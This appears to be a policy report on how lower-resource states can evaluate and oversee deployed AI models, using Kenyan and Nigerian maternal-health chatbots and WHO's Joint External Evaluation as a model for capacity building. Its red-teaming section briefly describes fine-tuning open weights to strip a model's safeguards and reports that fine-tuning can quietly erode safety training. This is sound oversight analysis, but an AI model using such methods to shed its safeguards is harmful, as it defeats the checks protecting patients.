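# Building national capacity to evaluate and oversee AI models in lower-resource states

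## Governments that deploy AI models they did not build

National capacity to evaluate and oversee AI is a state's ability to find out how the AI systems used on its territory behave and to act on what it finds. Few states train advanced models, and the companies that do are mostly in the United States and China. A clinic or welfare office elsewhere usually relies on a system adapted from one of these companies' models. Oversight is hardest for lower-resource states, meaning those with no frontier AI laboratory (a developer of the most capable models) and little public money, computing power or specialist staff for testing AI.

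In Kenya, patients at public clinics in 24 of the country's 47 counties can text questions about pregnancy to a service called PROMPTS, according to NPR's *Can an AI chatbot save lives by answering texts about pregnancy?* (2026). Jacaranda Health, a Nairobi non-profit, set up the service to send appointment reminders, but women began to reply with questions, which nurses answered. Questions have since risen from fewer than 100 a day to 15,000, and a language model now does much of the work, answering common questions and passing riskier ones to nurses. Jacaranda adapted the model from Gemma, a family of models that Google lets anyone download, and describes the system as "Gemma-based" on MIT Solve's *PROMPTS* page. Williams (2026), in *How one SMS service keeps AI working for 4.4 million mothers*, reports that by Jacaranda's count the service had reached 4.4 million mothers in Kenya, Ghana,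 Tanzania and Nigeria by 20 November 2026.

Citizen Digital's *PROMPTS* describes how Jacaranda deploys the service in public health centres with Kenya's Ministry of Health and the county governments. Responsibility is therefore divided among the state, which enrols the patients, a non-profit, which runs and alters the model, and the American company that trained it. *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women*, a randomised trial in 40 Kenyan health facilities, tested whether PROMPTS improved women's knowledge, preparedness and care. Its study period began in November 2021, before the release of Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama, the model family that PROMPTS used next. The trial is therefore good evidence about text-message support for pregnant women, but almost none about the answers that today's model gives them. A customer case study by AWS, Amazon's cloud business,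 describes a version built on Llama 3 that could respond to 70 percent of incoming questions, but Jacaranda has since moved to Gemma.

### What open weights change for an overseer

Gemma and Llama are open-weight models, which means anyone can download their trained parameters (the numbers that determine how a model turns an input into an output) and, with suitable hardware, run and alter them. Open weights provide less than open source usually does. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, so an outsider can study how the model behaves but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

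Holding a model's weights lets a state evaluate the model independently of its developer. A closed model runs on its developer's servers, and the developer decides who may test it and when to change or retire a version. A state that holds the weights can keep one version fixed, put the same questions to it many times, examine its internal workings and test it again after every change. It can do this without anyone's permission and without telling the developer what it finds. It can also keep its citizens' data in the country, which is one reason Jacaranda Health designed UlizaLlama, its Swahili adaptation of Llama, for organisations to run on their own servers.

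A government that runs an open-weight model on its own machines loses the developer's oversight. A company that serves a closed model can see the traffic, suspend an abusive account and fix a fault for every user at once. Google cannot monitor or recall a copy of Gemma on someone else's machine. If a later version of Gemma corrects a dangerous error, the old copies go on making the error until each operator replaces them. Özcan and colleagues note that, under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, developers should concentrate on safeguards before release and on warning downstream users, because open-weight models are so hard to monitor after release. Licence terms that forbid certain uses help little, since developers can rarely enforce them.

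Fine-tuning, which is further training on new data to fit a model to a language or task, carries a less obvious risk. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safety training through small, seemingly harmless changes, and standard evaluations often missed the damage. A developer's published safety results describe the model before anyone adapted it, so they would not show this damage either. This should worry lower-resource states in particular, because a local language or service is a common reason for adapting an open model.

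Whoever runs the system therefore has to monitor it, including the parts outside the model. Williams reports that response times for mothers in Ghana rose over one month from under 2 seconds to a peak of 45, while conventional outage monitors showed nothing offline. Jacaranda's staff traced the delay to missing pregnancy statuses in the records of about 5% of the 27,000 Ghanaian mothers on the service. The software kept retrying those records, which slowed replies to everyone else. No test of Gemma would have found this fault, which Jacaranda discovered because it was tracking response times itself.

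A deployed model can also be proprietary even when the model it was built from is public. HelpMum, a Nigerian organisation, built chatbots for maternal health and vaccination by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B, a public model from Meta with eight billion parameters. *Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare* (Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues, 2026) describes the fine-tuned versions as proprietary to HelpMum. A health ministry that deployed these chatbots could download Llama freely, but could examine the internals of the models patients talk to only on terms HelpMum agreed to.

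### Auditing, red-teaming and governing

All oversight of this kind draws on evaluation, an empirical test of what a model or system can do and how it behaves, and the choice of what to test matters a great deal. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes an assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar that runs Gemma 4 on an Android phone with no internet connection and draws its answers from 87 guideline documents. It is a research prototype and has not been field-tested. Ren evaluated the exact configuration meant for the phone and found that rewriting the model's standing instructions, without changing its weights, cut evasive "see a doctor" replies from about 33% of answers to 3%. Nobody could have predicted this from Gemma's general test scores alone. Ren also withdrew a bilingual English and Swahili version, reasoning that a safety-critical prompt should not be released in a language in which nobody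 has evaluated it.

An audit is a structured, independent examination of one system, its data or its effects, with documented findings. An audit of PROMPTS would cover the model's answers, the handover to nurses, the incomplete records in Ghana and the women whose urgent messages waited too long. Independence is the hardest requirement to meet. The HelpMum study had a strong design, in which licensed Nigerian physicians judged the answers without knowing which model had written them. However, Ajibade and colleagues are affiliated with HelpMum, so the study is a careful evaluation by the developer with independent judges and falls short of an audit.

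In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm so that its operators can fix the faults. A red team working on a pregnancy service might mix Swahili and English in one message, describe heavy bleeding in the indirect words a frightened teenager would use, or pretend to be a nurse asking for a drug dose. If the team has the model's weights, it can also fine-tune the model to see how little training it takes to remove its safeguards. Red-teaming produces a list of failures but does not estimate how often they happen in ordinary use, so a ministry that has paid for it may still need an audit.

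Governing an AI system falls to officials with no technical training, who must decide whether to buy it, what the contract must contain, and who can order it switched off. Governments rarely settle on one supplier, and *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a decision framework for the public sector, finds that national models typically coexist with commercial and open-source ones. *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (2026) compared a system built on a small open model and run on local hardware with a commercial chatbot that a national agency provides for questions about public services. It argues that small models can match the chatbot for well-defined administrative tasks. That argument does not extend to clinical questions, such as a midwife's question about eclampsia.

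A state can also use the contract to demand what the HelpMum arrangement leaves out: access to the fine-tuned weights for testing, notice before the supplier swaps one base model for another, and records of failures. A ministry needs some computing power to make use of these clauses, though not to write them.

### Which models these states use, and how far they trail

The African examples use small models from American companies. PROMPTS uses Gemma, which also runs on the Zanzibar phones, and the HelpMum chatbots use Llama 3.1 8B. *Algeria Approves Inter-Ministerial AI Roadmap Built on Sovereign Open-Source Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that Algeria's ministries agreed in August 2026 on a joint plan to deploy AI across public services using open-source models. *African governments become customers for local AI* (AfricaNewsAnalysis, 2026) describes many African developers as putting "a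 local skin" on existing models. It also reports a United Nations count of 21 AI applications that Kenya, Malawi, Rwanda, South Africa, Togo and Zambia have identified for themselves, at stages from early planning to deployment, but does not break the count down by underlying model.

Wider adoption figures are rough. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of people using AI at over 50% in some countries and likely below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. These figures cover AI of every kind and may well miss people who use it unknowingly, such as a woman who texts a clinic's number and gets a reply from an AI. Adoption of open-weight models is usually measured by downloads. According to Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels research institute, Hugging Face, the main public repository, held more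 than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025, and five of its ten most downloaded were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. Download counts don't distinguish a ministry from a hobbyist, so the number of governments that depend on open weights can only be guessed.

Researchers have measured the capability gap much better. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first scored as high as a given open model on a composite index of benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, trailed by 177 days. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open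 model comes out, so Kimi's was only 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026.

These estimates probably make open models look slightly better than they are. A similarly titled analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on benchmarks with public questions and by 8 to 10 months on those with private questions. One likely reason is that public questions end up in training data.

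The more serious problem for a health ministry is that the headline gap concerns models it cannot run. The Korean journalist 송 (2026) reports in *키미 K3.1 프로, 오푸스 5.5보다 작업당 비용 2.8배 저렴* that Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters. That is 350 times as many as the Llama model that HelpMum adapted. Compressed to four bits per parameter, Kimi would fill about 1,400 gigabytes, while the similarly compressed Gemma file on the Zanzibar phones takes up 3.66 gigabytes. Ren tested models of different sizes on HealthBench, a set of health questions with marking criteria written by physicians. Quality rose roughly fivefold between the phone-sized model and a 30-billion-parameter model on a server, then levelled off towards the frontier. A state that can afford one good server may therefore get answers close to the best available on this kind of question, while a state that depends on phones gets much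 worse ones, however recent the latest Chinese release is.

The three-month figure also matters because when testers find a dangerous ability in a closed model, an overseer elsewhere should expect a downloadable model to have it within a few months to a year. A government with no evaluators would have little time to hire its first.

### Why look to public health

Poorer countries have faced a similar problem with disease. The binding International Health Regulations (IHR) require states to be able to detect, report and respond to health emergencies. The current version dates from 2005 and covers nearly every country. A government must assess an alarming event within 48 hours of learning of it, and must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of judging that it may be an international emergency. It must also maintain core capacities, including surveillance and laboratory services.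 The IHR contain no penalty for failing to comply, and most states missed the first deadline for building these capacities, in 2012. Closely related work on biosafety aims to prevent accidental exposure to pathogens, and work on biosecurity aims to prevent their theft or misuse.

Foreign governments and international bodies have tried five main ways of helping countries to meet these demands:

- Outside scoring, in which foreign and national experts together rate a country's capacities in a Joint External Evaluation.
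- Funded plans. A government writes a costed national action plan for health security to close the gaps that the assessment found, and looks for donors to pay for it.
- Laboratory construction, in which a foreign government pays for a high-containment building where staff can handle dangerous pathogens.
- Stepwise accreditation. Medical laboratories in the WHO's African region earn stars under a scheme called SLIPTA as they approach international standards, and a training programme, SLMTA, helps them to climb.
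- Field training, in which public-health staff learn to detect and investigate outbreaks by working on real ones.

This record is useful because it is long and includes failures. Many of the difficulties have little to do with biology. Somebody has to decide what counts as adequate, and a low score may or may not bring money. Trained staff leave for better pay. A donated laboratory still needs electricity and spare parts after the donor leaves. A country that sets up an AI testing unit with foreign help can expect all of these difficulties, and assistance for AI oversight is too new to show how they turn out.

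Comparing software to pathogens can mislead, though. The cholera bacterium is much the same in Lusaka as in London, so a laboratory can check its result against a reference sample and expect the method to work for years. Good advice about bleeding in pregnancy depends on the language, the national guidelines and the distance to a hospital, and the model that gives it may no longer be available next year, as PROMPTS has already shown. Much biosafety spending goes to containment, which has no counterpart for a file that anyone can copy. But software has one advantage for poorer states, because an evaluator in Lilongwe can have exactly the same model as an evaluator in a rich country, without a freezer, an airlock or an export permit for samples.

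The other difference is legal. AI has no equivalent of the IHR, so no worldwide treaty obliges a state to be able to test the models it uses or to report a serious failure to a common body. Özcan and colleagues found no international consensus on open-weight models as of mid-2025. The importance of a treaty is easy to overstate, since many governments missed the IHR's own deadline without penalty. But the regulations did supply a list of capacities that states had agreed to before foreign experts assessed them. For AI, someone must first draw up that list, and it will most likely be whoever pays for the assessment.

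## The Joint External Evaluation of outbreak preparedness

The World Health Organization (WHO) based the Joint External Evaluation (JEE) on the capacities that states agreed to build under the International Health Regulations (IHR). Each item is scored from 1 to 5. COVID-19 arrived four years after the first reviews, when nearly a hundred countries had scores, so researchers could test the scores against how countries fared in the pandemic.

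Before the Joint External Evaluation (JEE), WHO relied on governments' self-assessments, which it used from 2010 to monitor 13 core capacities. *Analysis of results from the Joint External Evaluation* (Gupta, Kraemer and colleagues, 2018) describes complaints that these reports lacked transparency and probably overstated what many countries could do. After the 2014–2016 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, expert committees urged WHO to add outside assessment, and WHO published the first JEE tool in February 2016.

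### How a review works

Reviews are voluntary under the IHR and start when a government asks for one. Under WHO's *Joint external evaluation tool* (2022), officials from several ministries first score their own country and collect documents to support each score. The team has to be broad because the tool covers farms, borders and police as well as hospitals. South Sudan's team of 25 people, from ministries that included justice, petroleum and immigration, completed the self-assessment in five days in October 2017, according to *Joint external evaluation of the international health regulations (2005) capacity*. Another country reviewed that year used 45 national experts and took six months.

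The foreign team reads the self-assessment and then visits. Most visits on WHO's *Joint External Evaluation* mission list last five or six days, and Ghana's ran from 10 to 14 February 2025. The visitors question their hosts, tour laboratories and other sites, and settle each score by consensus. The rules limit bargaining by requiring documentary evidence for every answer and granting a level only when a country has everything listed for that level and the ones below it. A single missing law can therefore keep a country's score low even if its laboratories work well.

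The team's report gives the scores, describes the gaps and names three to five priority actions in each of 19 technical areas. That makes 57 to 95 priorities, too many for a health minister to know where to begin. The host government sees the draft before WHO publishes the final version, and is then supposed to turn the findings into its national action plan. WHO tells governments that openness about gaps helps to bring in donors, so a poor country has some reason to accept low scores, along with the usual reasons to want high ones.

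By mid-2026, WHO had counted 193 review missions in 126 countries, with 11 more planned, but only 105 reports. Although some of the missing reports may be late, the gap is large for a process meant to end in publication. Rich countries are reviewed too, including Germany in 2019 and the United States in 2024, which makes the JEE easier to present as peer review than as an inspection of poor countries by rich ones.

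### The technical areas and the third edition

A score of 1 means a country has nothing in place, and a 2 means it has made a start. At 3, the capacity exists but its future is not secure. At 4, it has reliable funding, and at 5, it works fully and the country is helping others build theirs. Researchers and WHO often convert the scores to percentages. The averages below come from WHO's May 2025 dashboard and cover countries at every income level.

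| Group | Technical areas and average scores (%) |
|---|---|
| Prevent | Legal instruments 42; financing 49; IHR coordination 50; antimicrobial resistance 43; diseases that pass from animals to people 45; food safety 43; biosafety and biosecurity 40; immunisation 69 |
| Detect | Laboratories 51; surveillance 64; workforce 44 |
| Respond | Emergency management 48; links between health and security authorities 50; health services 52; infection control 42; risk communication 49 |
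| Borders and other hazards | Points of entry 48; chemical events 41; radiation emergencies 45 |

Immunisation and surveillance score well above the other areas. Both have had decades of dedicated programmes, whereas few ministries have a budget line for chemical accidents or laboratory security.

WHO revised the tool in 2018 and again in 2022, the second time to incorporate lessons from COVID-19. The third edition still has 19 areas, but the number of indicators rose from 49 to 56. WHO split law and financing into separate areas, merged emergency preparedness with emergency operations centres, and moved the indicators on international reporting into the area on coordination. It also gave health services and infection control their own areas. New indicators measure whether a country can find extra staff in an emergency, manage emergency supplies and keep ordinary health services running.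 Reviewers now also ask what a country does for vulnerable groups. WHO's *Joint external evaluation tool* page describes the changes to biosafety and biosecurity as minor edits.

### Biosafety and biosecurity from level 1 to level 5

The tool has two indicators for biosafety and biosecurity, one for the national system and one for training. The first works like this:

| Level | What the national system looks like |
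|---|---|
| 1 | The country lacks the elements of a risk-based system, such as policies and proper funding. |
| 2 | Officials have started an inventory of dangerous pathogens and the facilities that hold them. They are drafting rules on who may possess and use them. |
| 3 | Officials are finishing the inventory and the rules, along with procedures for reporting containment failures. They have begun to move dangerous stocks into fewer laboratories and to introduce tests that do not require growing the live organism. |
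| 4 | The rules are in force and officials keep the inventory up to date. They are completing the move into fewer laboratories, and laboratories use the safer tests, respond to incidents and document their waste disposal. |
| 5 | Ministries pay for the whole system, including the upkeep of buildings and equipment, and periodically review whether it works. |

On the training indicator, a country at level 2 has worked out what training its laboratory staff need but has not delivered it. At level 4, every relevant facility has a training programme. Level 5 also requires biosafety teaching in university courses and periodic checks of what staff can do.

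A country can move from level 1 to level 3 largely by drafting documents and starting processes. Moving from 3 to 4 is harder because the country has to enforce its rules and take pathogen collections away from institutes that may not want to give them up. The wording of level 4 also leaves room for dispute, so two careful teams could reasonably give the same country different scores. WHO's general scale defines level 4 as a capacity that is sustainable for a few years, but the biosafety table describes a level 4 system as "developed, but not sustainable".

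Most poorer countries are near the bottom of this scale. Gupta and colleagues examined the first 55 countries with public results, of which 38 were low-income or lower-middle-income. The median score for biosecurity was 2, and the middle half of countries scored between 2 and 3. WHO's 2025 average for biosecurity is 40%, the lowest of the 19 areas, which corresponds to a score of 2 if the percentage is a share of the maximum. WHO does not break that average down by income. *Joint External Evaluation scores and communicable disease deaths* (Jain, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) gives overall scores by income group, but its table puts only two of 96 countries in the low-income group, which is almost certainly a mistake because 44 of the 96 are African. Its median overall score for African countries, 38%, is a safer guide.

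A typical low-income country has probably begun to list its dangerous pathogens and to draft a law about them, but has finished neither. AI oversight needs a similar inventory, because a government cannot test the models its clinics and welfare offices use if it does not know which ones they are.

### Scores and health before the pandemic

Gupta and colleagues tested whether the JEE measures what it is supposed to measure. For each of 55 countries, they combined the 19 area scores into one index. They then compared the index with national statistics using rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and equals 0 when two rankings are unrelated. The index had a correlation of 0.84 with life expectancy and −0.87 with deaths among children under five. They concluded that the JEE is probably an accurate measure of public-health capacity.

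Wealth could also explain these correlations. The index correlated almost as strongly with national income per person (0.81), and rich countries tend to have both longer lives and better laboratories. Among the 23 African countries alone, the correlation fell to 0.17 with income and 0.34 with life expectancy, and neither differed reliably from zero. Only the correlation with child deaths, at −0.59, still did. Correlations often weaken in a small group of similar countries, so this does not prove the scores wrong. But an African government that wants to compare itself with its neighbours has much weaker evidence to go on than the headline figures suggest.

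In the same analysis, a single underlying factor accounted for 71% of the variation across the 19 areas. Countries that did well in one area mostly did well in the others, so the separate scores provide less independent information than they appear to.

Jain and colleagues accounted for wealth more directly. They used regression, a method that estimates how one quantity changes with another while holding others fixed, to relate JEE scores to deaths from communicable disease in 91 countries in 2019. They adjusted for age, income per person, access to health services, tourist arrivals and the strength of democracy. Each additional percentage point on the JEE was associated with roughly 3% fewer deaths, so a country ten points ahead of another would have had about a quarter fewer. The data come from one point in time, so they cannot show that better preparedness caused the difference, but the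 association remained after adjustments that Gupta and colleagues had not made.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases mortality*, found a similar pattern in 96 countries. Higher JEE scores were associated with fewer deaths from influenza and pneumonia and with less malaria, but not with significantly less HIV or tuberculosis. The strongest result was that high-scoring countries gave more children a second dose of measles vaccine, which is partly circular because measles vaccination is one of the JEE indicators.

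### The failure to predict COVID-19

Countries with higher scores seemed to fare worse during COVID-19. Lee and colleagues give the example of the United States, which scored 82% in 2016 but recorded four times as many COVID-19 deaths per million people as Bangladesh, which scored 46%. *How did pandemic preparedness measures get it so wrong?* (López González, June 2021) quotes a researcher as saying that people wanted to believe they were measuring something valuable for a pandemic, and that COVID-19 "has shown maybe that's not the case".

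Jain and colleagues tested the claim statistically in the same 91 countries. They compared JEE scores with recorded COVID-19 deaths at three, six and twelve months into the pandemic, adjusting for the share of people aged 65 and over, access to health services, health spending and the strictness of government restrictions. At three months, each extra JEE point was associated with about 5% more deaths. At six and twelve months, the scores had no significant relationship with deaths. The paper gives the twelve-month coefficient as −0.03 in one place and 0.03 in another, but it is not significant with either sign. The scores were therefore not a useful guide to COVID-19 deaths for governments, although they tracked deaths from familiar diseases fairly well.

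They suggest that part of the reason is what reviewers look for. The JEE checks whether a country has laboratories, plans and procedures, but pays much less attention to how good they are or how fast they can expand. In April 2020 the United States was approaching four million COVID-19 tests, while Nigeria, with almost two-thirds as many people, had done nearly 7,000. A laboratory network that is adequate for cholera can be far too small for a pandemic. Readiness reviews for AI have the same weakness because they record laws and institutions without testing any system.

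Lee and colleagues likewise found that JEE scores predicted COVID-19 outcomes poorly, but this part of their study deserves little weight. Their summary table lists an average of more than 276,000 COVID-19 deaths per million people, which would mean that over a quarter of the population had died. The columns are probably mislabelled, which makes it hard to be sure which outcome each result describes.

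A more revealing study compared JEE scores with what governments did, rather than with death rates. *Global Health Security Preparedness and Response* (Nguyen, Brown and colleagues, 2021) covered 23 countries, 18 of them in Africa, that had a JEE between 2016 and 2018 and had asked the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) for help with COVID-19. Between April and August 2020, staff in the CDC's country offices rated how well each government was handling practical tasks, such as keeping a roster of trained responders. The researchers matched 28 of these ratings to eight JEE indicators and converted both to a three-point scale, which gave them 163 pairs of scores.

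The two scores agreed in 42.3% of pairs, only slightly more than the 37% or so expected by chance given how many high, middling and low scores each side awarded. Where they differed, the JEE score was usually higher. CDC staff confirmed seven of the JEE's 37 top marks and gave the lowest rating to nine. Agreement was highest (62%) on whether an emergency operations centre had plans and procedures, and lowest (16%) on whether the country could activate its emergency operations. The JEE was therefore a more reliable record of whether plans existed than of whether anyone could carry them out.

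The study is limited because only CDC staff gave the second set of ratings, using a tool that nobody had used before, two to four years after the JEEs. Capacity can decline in that time. But the researchers had expected it to stay level or improve, which would not explain why the JEE scores were higher than the later ratings.

### Age, uncounted deaths and political leadership

Comparing COVID-19 deaths between countries can make poor countries' responses look better than they were, partly because their populations tend to be younger. About 80% of recorded COVID-19 deaths were among people aged 60 and over, so a young country such as Uganda would have lost fewer people than Italy even with identical health services. But Jain and colleagues adjusted for age, and the scores still failed to predict deaths.

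The other problem is undercounting, which is harder to correct. A country with good laboratories and death registration identifies its COVID-19 deaths, while a country without them often records no cause of death. Since the JEE gives marks for laboratories and surveillance, a high-scoring country should report a larger share of its deaths, which makes preparedness look harmful.

In *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024) estimated the size of this effect by dividing each country's reported deaths by a modelled estimate of its true total. High-income countries had reported about 75% of their COVID-19 deaths by the end of 2021, and sub-Saharan Africa about 9%. At those rates, if two regions each lost 200 people per 100,000, one would report about 149 of those deaths and the other about 18.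 A gap that large could easily hide a real benefit from preparedness.

Ledesma and colleagues tested whether preparedness was associated with fewer pandemic deaths, using the Global Health Security (GHS) Index, a rival to the JEE first published in 2019. The index's researchers score countries from public information, without an invitation or a visit. Its *Other Resources* page says it gives more weight than the JEE to what a country can do and to background conditions such as those in government. Earlier studies, which used reported deaths, had found that countries with high index scores did worse in the pandemic. When Ledesma and colleagues used modelled death totals instead and adjusted for age and income, the relationship reversed. A 10% higher index score was associated with about 16% fewer deaths in the first 100 days. At 300 days the figure was about 10%, at the edge of statistical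 significance.

An earlier paper by the same lead author, Ledesma (2023), also adjusted for age and undercounting. The GHS Index team summarises its finding as lower pandemic mortality in the vast majority of countries that began with strong capacities. Some of the researchers worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that helps to run the index, and so had an interest in the result.

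These results weaken the claim that preparedness was useless, but they give the JEE only limited support. They depend on modelled deaths, and the models have the least data in the countries that record the fewest deaths. They also concern a different score. Boyd and Wilson (2023), in *Ready or not?*, point out that the part of the index that best predicted COVID-19 outcomes was its "risk environment" category, which the JEE lacks. That category covers matters such as government effectiveness and public trust in medical advice, so a country could do badly on all of them and still have excellent JEE scores.

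Political leadership is the clearest example. A 2021 preprint covering 94 countries compared JEE scores with a magazine's index of how well governments handled the pandemic. The United States scored 87 out of 100 on the JEE but 19 for its response as of August 2020, while Senegal scored 45 on the JEE and 89 for its response. After adjustment for testing and the quality of the response, higher JEE scores were associated with fewer reported cases, the opposite of what most studies found. The association with deaths was not statistically significant.

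This is weak evidence for the JEE, because only 16 countries had all the data needed. Jain and colleagues also object to the adjustment for testing, since the number of tests a country carries out partly depends on how many people are ill. The preprint is more convincing in its simpler finding that preparedness and political response had no reliable relationship among those 16 countries, so a government could have one without the other.

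### What the scores are for

Defenders of the JEE reply that its purpose, as WHO states it, is to measure a country's progress and identify its most urgent needs so that governments and donors know where to spend, not to forecast deaths. On this view, a laboratory's inability to test for yellow fever is worth fixing whether or not that would have changed the death toll in 2020. Such capacities may be necessary for a good response but not sufficient. Defenders add that governments can hold one another to a promise to build laboratories far more easily than to a promise to elect competent leaders.

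The reply answers the studies of death rates well. A car inspection is useful even though it does not predict who will crash, because so much depends on the driver. The reply is weaker against Nguyen and colleagues, who looked at capabilities rather than deaths. They asked whether countries could do the specific things they had been scored on, and often the countries apparently could not. If an emergency system scores 4 but fails to start, the JEE has missed a gap it was meant to find.

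Governments and international bodies have sometimes used the scores as forecasts and not only as lists of gaps, and people will use a national score this way if nobody offers them a better forecast. Early in the pandemic, WHO used countries' self-reported scores to judge how ready they were for COVID-19, and concluded that half of the countries it reviewed had strong operational readiness.

A stronger remedy would be to watch the system work. Jain and colleagues recommend simulation exercises and reviews after real emergencies, both of which WHO already includes among its voluntary assessments. An exercise shows within hours whether the duty officer answers the telephone. Governments may still prefer a meeting about documents because an exercise is more embarrassing.

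### Compulsory self-reports

The JEE did not replace self-assessment. Every state bound by the IHR must still report on its own capacities each year using a standard WHO questionnaire. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHA79 Documents reveal fragmented nature of the WHO’s Work in Health Emergencies*, reports that 191 of 197 states did so in 2025. Self-reports therefore cover far more countries than the JEE. They also cost little and are done every year rather than every four or five, but nobody from outside the country has to agree with the answers.

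Self-reported scores have some value. *Analyzing self-evaluation capacity scores related to infectious disease control* cites a study of outbreaks between 2010 and 2016 in which a 10% rise in self-reported capacity was associated with 14% to 20% fewer disease events that crossed borders. Governments also sometimes lower their own scores, which makes the scores more credible than if they only ever rose. In WHO's Western Pacific region, the average self-reported score rose from 68% in 2021 to 72% in 2022, then fell to 66% in 2023.

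Long-term trends are harder to judge. According to the World Bank's *Indicator* notes, a new questionnaire in 2018 limits comparison with earlier years. Ramakrishnan, writing for the advocacy group Third World Network, complains that WHO's 2026 report to its member states gave the number of self-reports but not which capacities had improved.

The same report also included a measure of states' behaviour that did not rely on their own scoring. Nearly every state files its annual questionnaire, but when WHO sent states 255 requests to verify possible health threats in 2025, they answered only 61% within 24 hours.

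Tracking between JEEs also mixes self-reports with outside scores. The Global Health Security Agenda, a partnership of governments, explains on its *Where are we now?* page that it updates members' scores in 16 of the 19 technical areas from self-reports and in the other three from the Global Health Security Index. This fills the gaps between evaluations, but a country's score can change because the source changed, even if its preparedness did not.

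### What repeat reviews can show

WHO recommends a new JEE every four to five years, and second reviews are now common. Angola had one in November 2019 and another in September 2023, according to WHO's list. Others have waited longer, such as South Sudan, which first scored itself in October 2017 and whose next review WHO lists for September 2024. The 193 missions outnumber the 126 countries by 67, but some of the extra missions are not repeat reviews, because WHO lists separate missions for Zanzibar and for two cities in Yemen.

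The averages do not show an obvious improvement. Lee and colleagues calculated a mean score of 2.70 out of 5, or 54%, for reviews between 2016 and 2019. The 19 area averages on WHO's dashboard for May 2025 have a mean of about 48%. The lower figure does not show that the world became less prepared, because the two figures cover different sets of countries and average the scores in slightly different ways. The tool also changed in between, and a government that still meets every earlier requirement can score lower because the third edition requires more.

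A fair comparison has to follow the same country on an indicator whose wording has stayed much the same. Biosafety and biosecurity is a good choice because WHO barely changed it in 2022. If a country moved from 2 to 3, a reader can check both reports to see whether it finished its inventory of pathogens and how far it got with its law. The written findings are more useful than the scores, because a one-point rise can reflect several years of work or just a draft regulation.

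## The Global Health Security Agenda and the funding that followed assessment

A Joint External Evaluation (JEE) ends with a list of gaps, most of which cost money to close. The International Health Regulations (IHR) did not create a fund for this work, and only about a fifth of countries reported meeting the 2012 deadline. The Congressional Research Service's *The Global Health Security Agenda (GHSA)* reports that many observers argued poorer states needed help with the cost.

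The United States and other governments launched the Global Health Security Agenda in 2014 to speed up compliance. According to *Global Health Security* (2021), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office, the US promised to pay for capacity building in a first group of 17 countries and to help 15 more write five-year road maps. By March 2020, the two main agencies, USAID and the CDC, had spent about $1 billion of the money Congress provided for 2015 to 2019. That money went to at least 34 countries, an average of no more than about $6 million per country per year. Funding then grew. The U.S. Government's *Global Health Security Agenda Annual Report* (2021) reports more than $480 million for 2020 alone, when 19 countries were receiving intensive support. By 2024, the US had more than 50 partner countries.

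### From scores to plans to money

The national action plan that follows a JEE usually covers five years and gives an estimated cost for each activity. The government and its donors then decide what to pay for, and the next JEE should show whether capacity improved.

Many countries have not completed these steps, at least in public. Weets, Eaneff and Katz (2024), in *An incomplete picture*, counted 119 countries with a JEE as of September 2023. Of these, 82 had written a plan, 14 had published one on WHO's website, and nine had published costs for individual activities. WHO's *National Action Plan for Health Security* page now counts 98 countries with a plan. Governments may show donors more than they publish, but nobody else can check whether unpublished plans are realistic.

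The published costs are often too low. Weets and colleagues found that governments had listed expensive items at zero cost, mostly without explanation. Liberia's plan, for example, put no cost on buying yellow fever vaccine. Even so, the totals are large compared with the aid available. *Spatial and temporal distribution of infectious disease epidemics* reports that the costs of 30 African plans range from about $7 million in Eswatini to $700 million in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Global estimates range from $107 billion to $204 billion over five years.

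Funding is harder to trace because WHO counts plans but not their funding. Uganda is one of the few countries with figures. *Contribution of the one health approach to strengthening health security in Uganda* examined 96 activities in five technical areas about a year after the government launched its plan. Of these, 36.5% were fully funded, 40.6% were partially funded and the rest had no funding. *From continental strategy to country implementation* reviewed 12 African health financing strategies. All of them made health security a priority, but only three specified a budget for it.

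### Sierra Leone's plan

In 2016, Sierra Leone, one of the three countries worst hit by the West African Ebola epidemic, became the sixth country to volunteer for a JEE. *Improving global health security through implementation of the National Action Plan* (Njuguna, Vandi and colleagues, 2023) reports that the government finished its national action plan in 2018 with help from WHO and the CDC. The plan covered 2018 to 2022 and would cost $291 million, or about $58 million a year, roughly ten times what the US had been spending in an average partner country.

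The plan had no central fund. The official in charge of each technical area had to find money for it, so areas with few interested donors, such as chemical accidents and food safety, fell behind. Each year officials rescored the country using the JEE tool and chose three or four activities per area. By their own scoring, capacity in human health rose from 44% in 2018 to 57% in 2020, then fell to 51% in 2021, when they switched to the tool's stricter third edition.

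The government later extended the plan to 2024 because of COVID-19 and delays in funding. Fofanah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the implementation of Sierra Leone’s first National Action Plan*, report how much of it had funding by the end:

| Funding status | Activities | Total cost ($ million) | Average cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved or committed | 103 | 107.8 | 1.05 |
| Unfunded | 39 | 160.5 | 4.12 |
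| No details reported | 24 | 22.8 | 0.95 |

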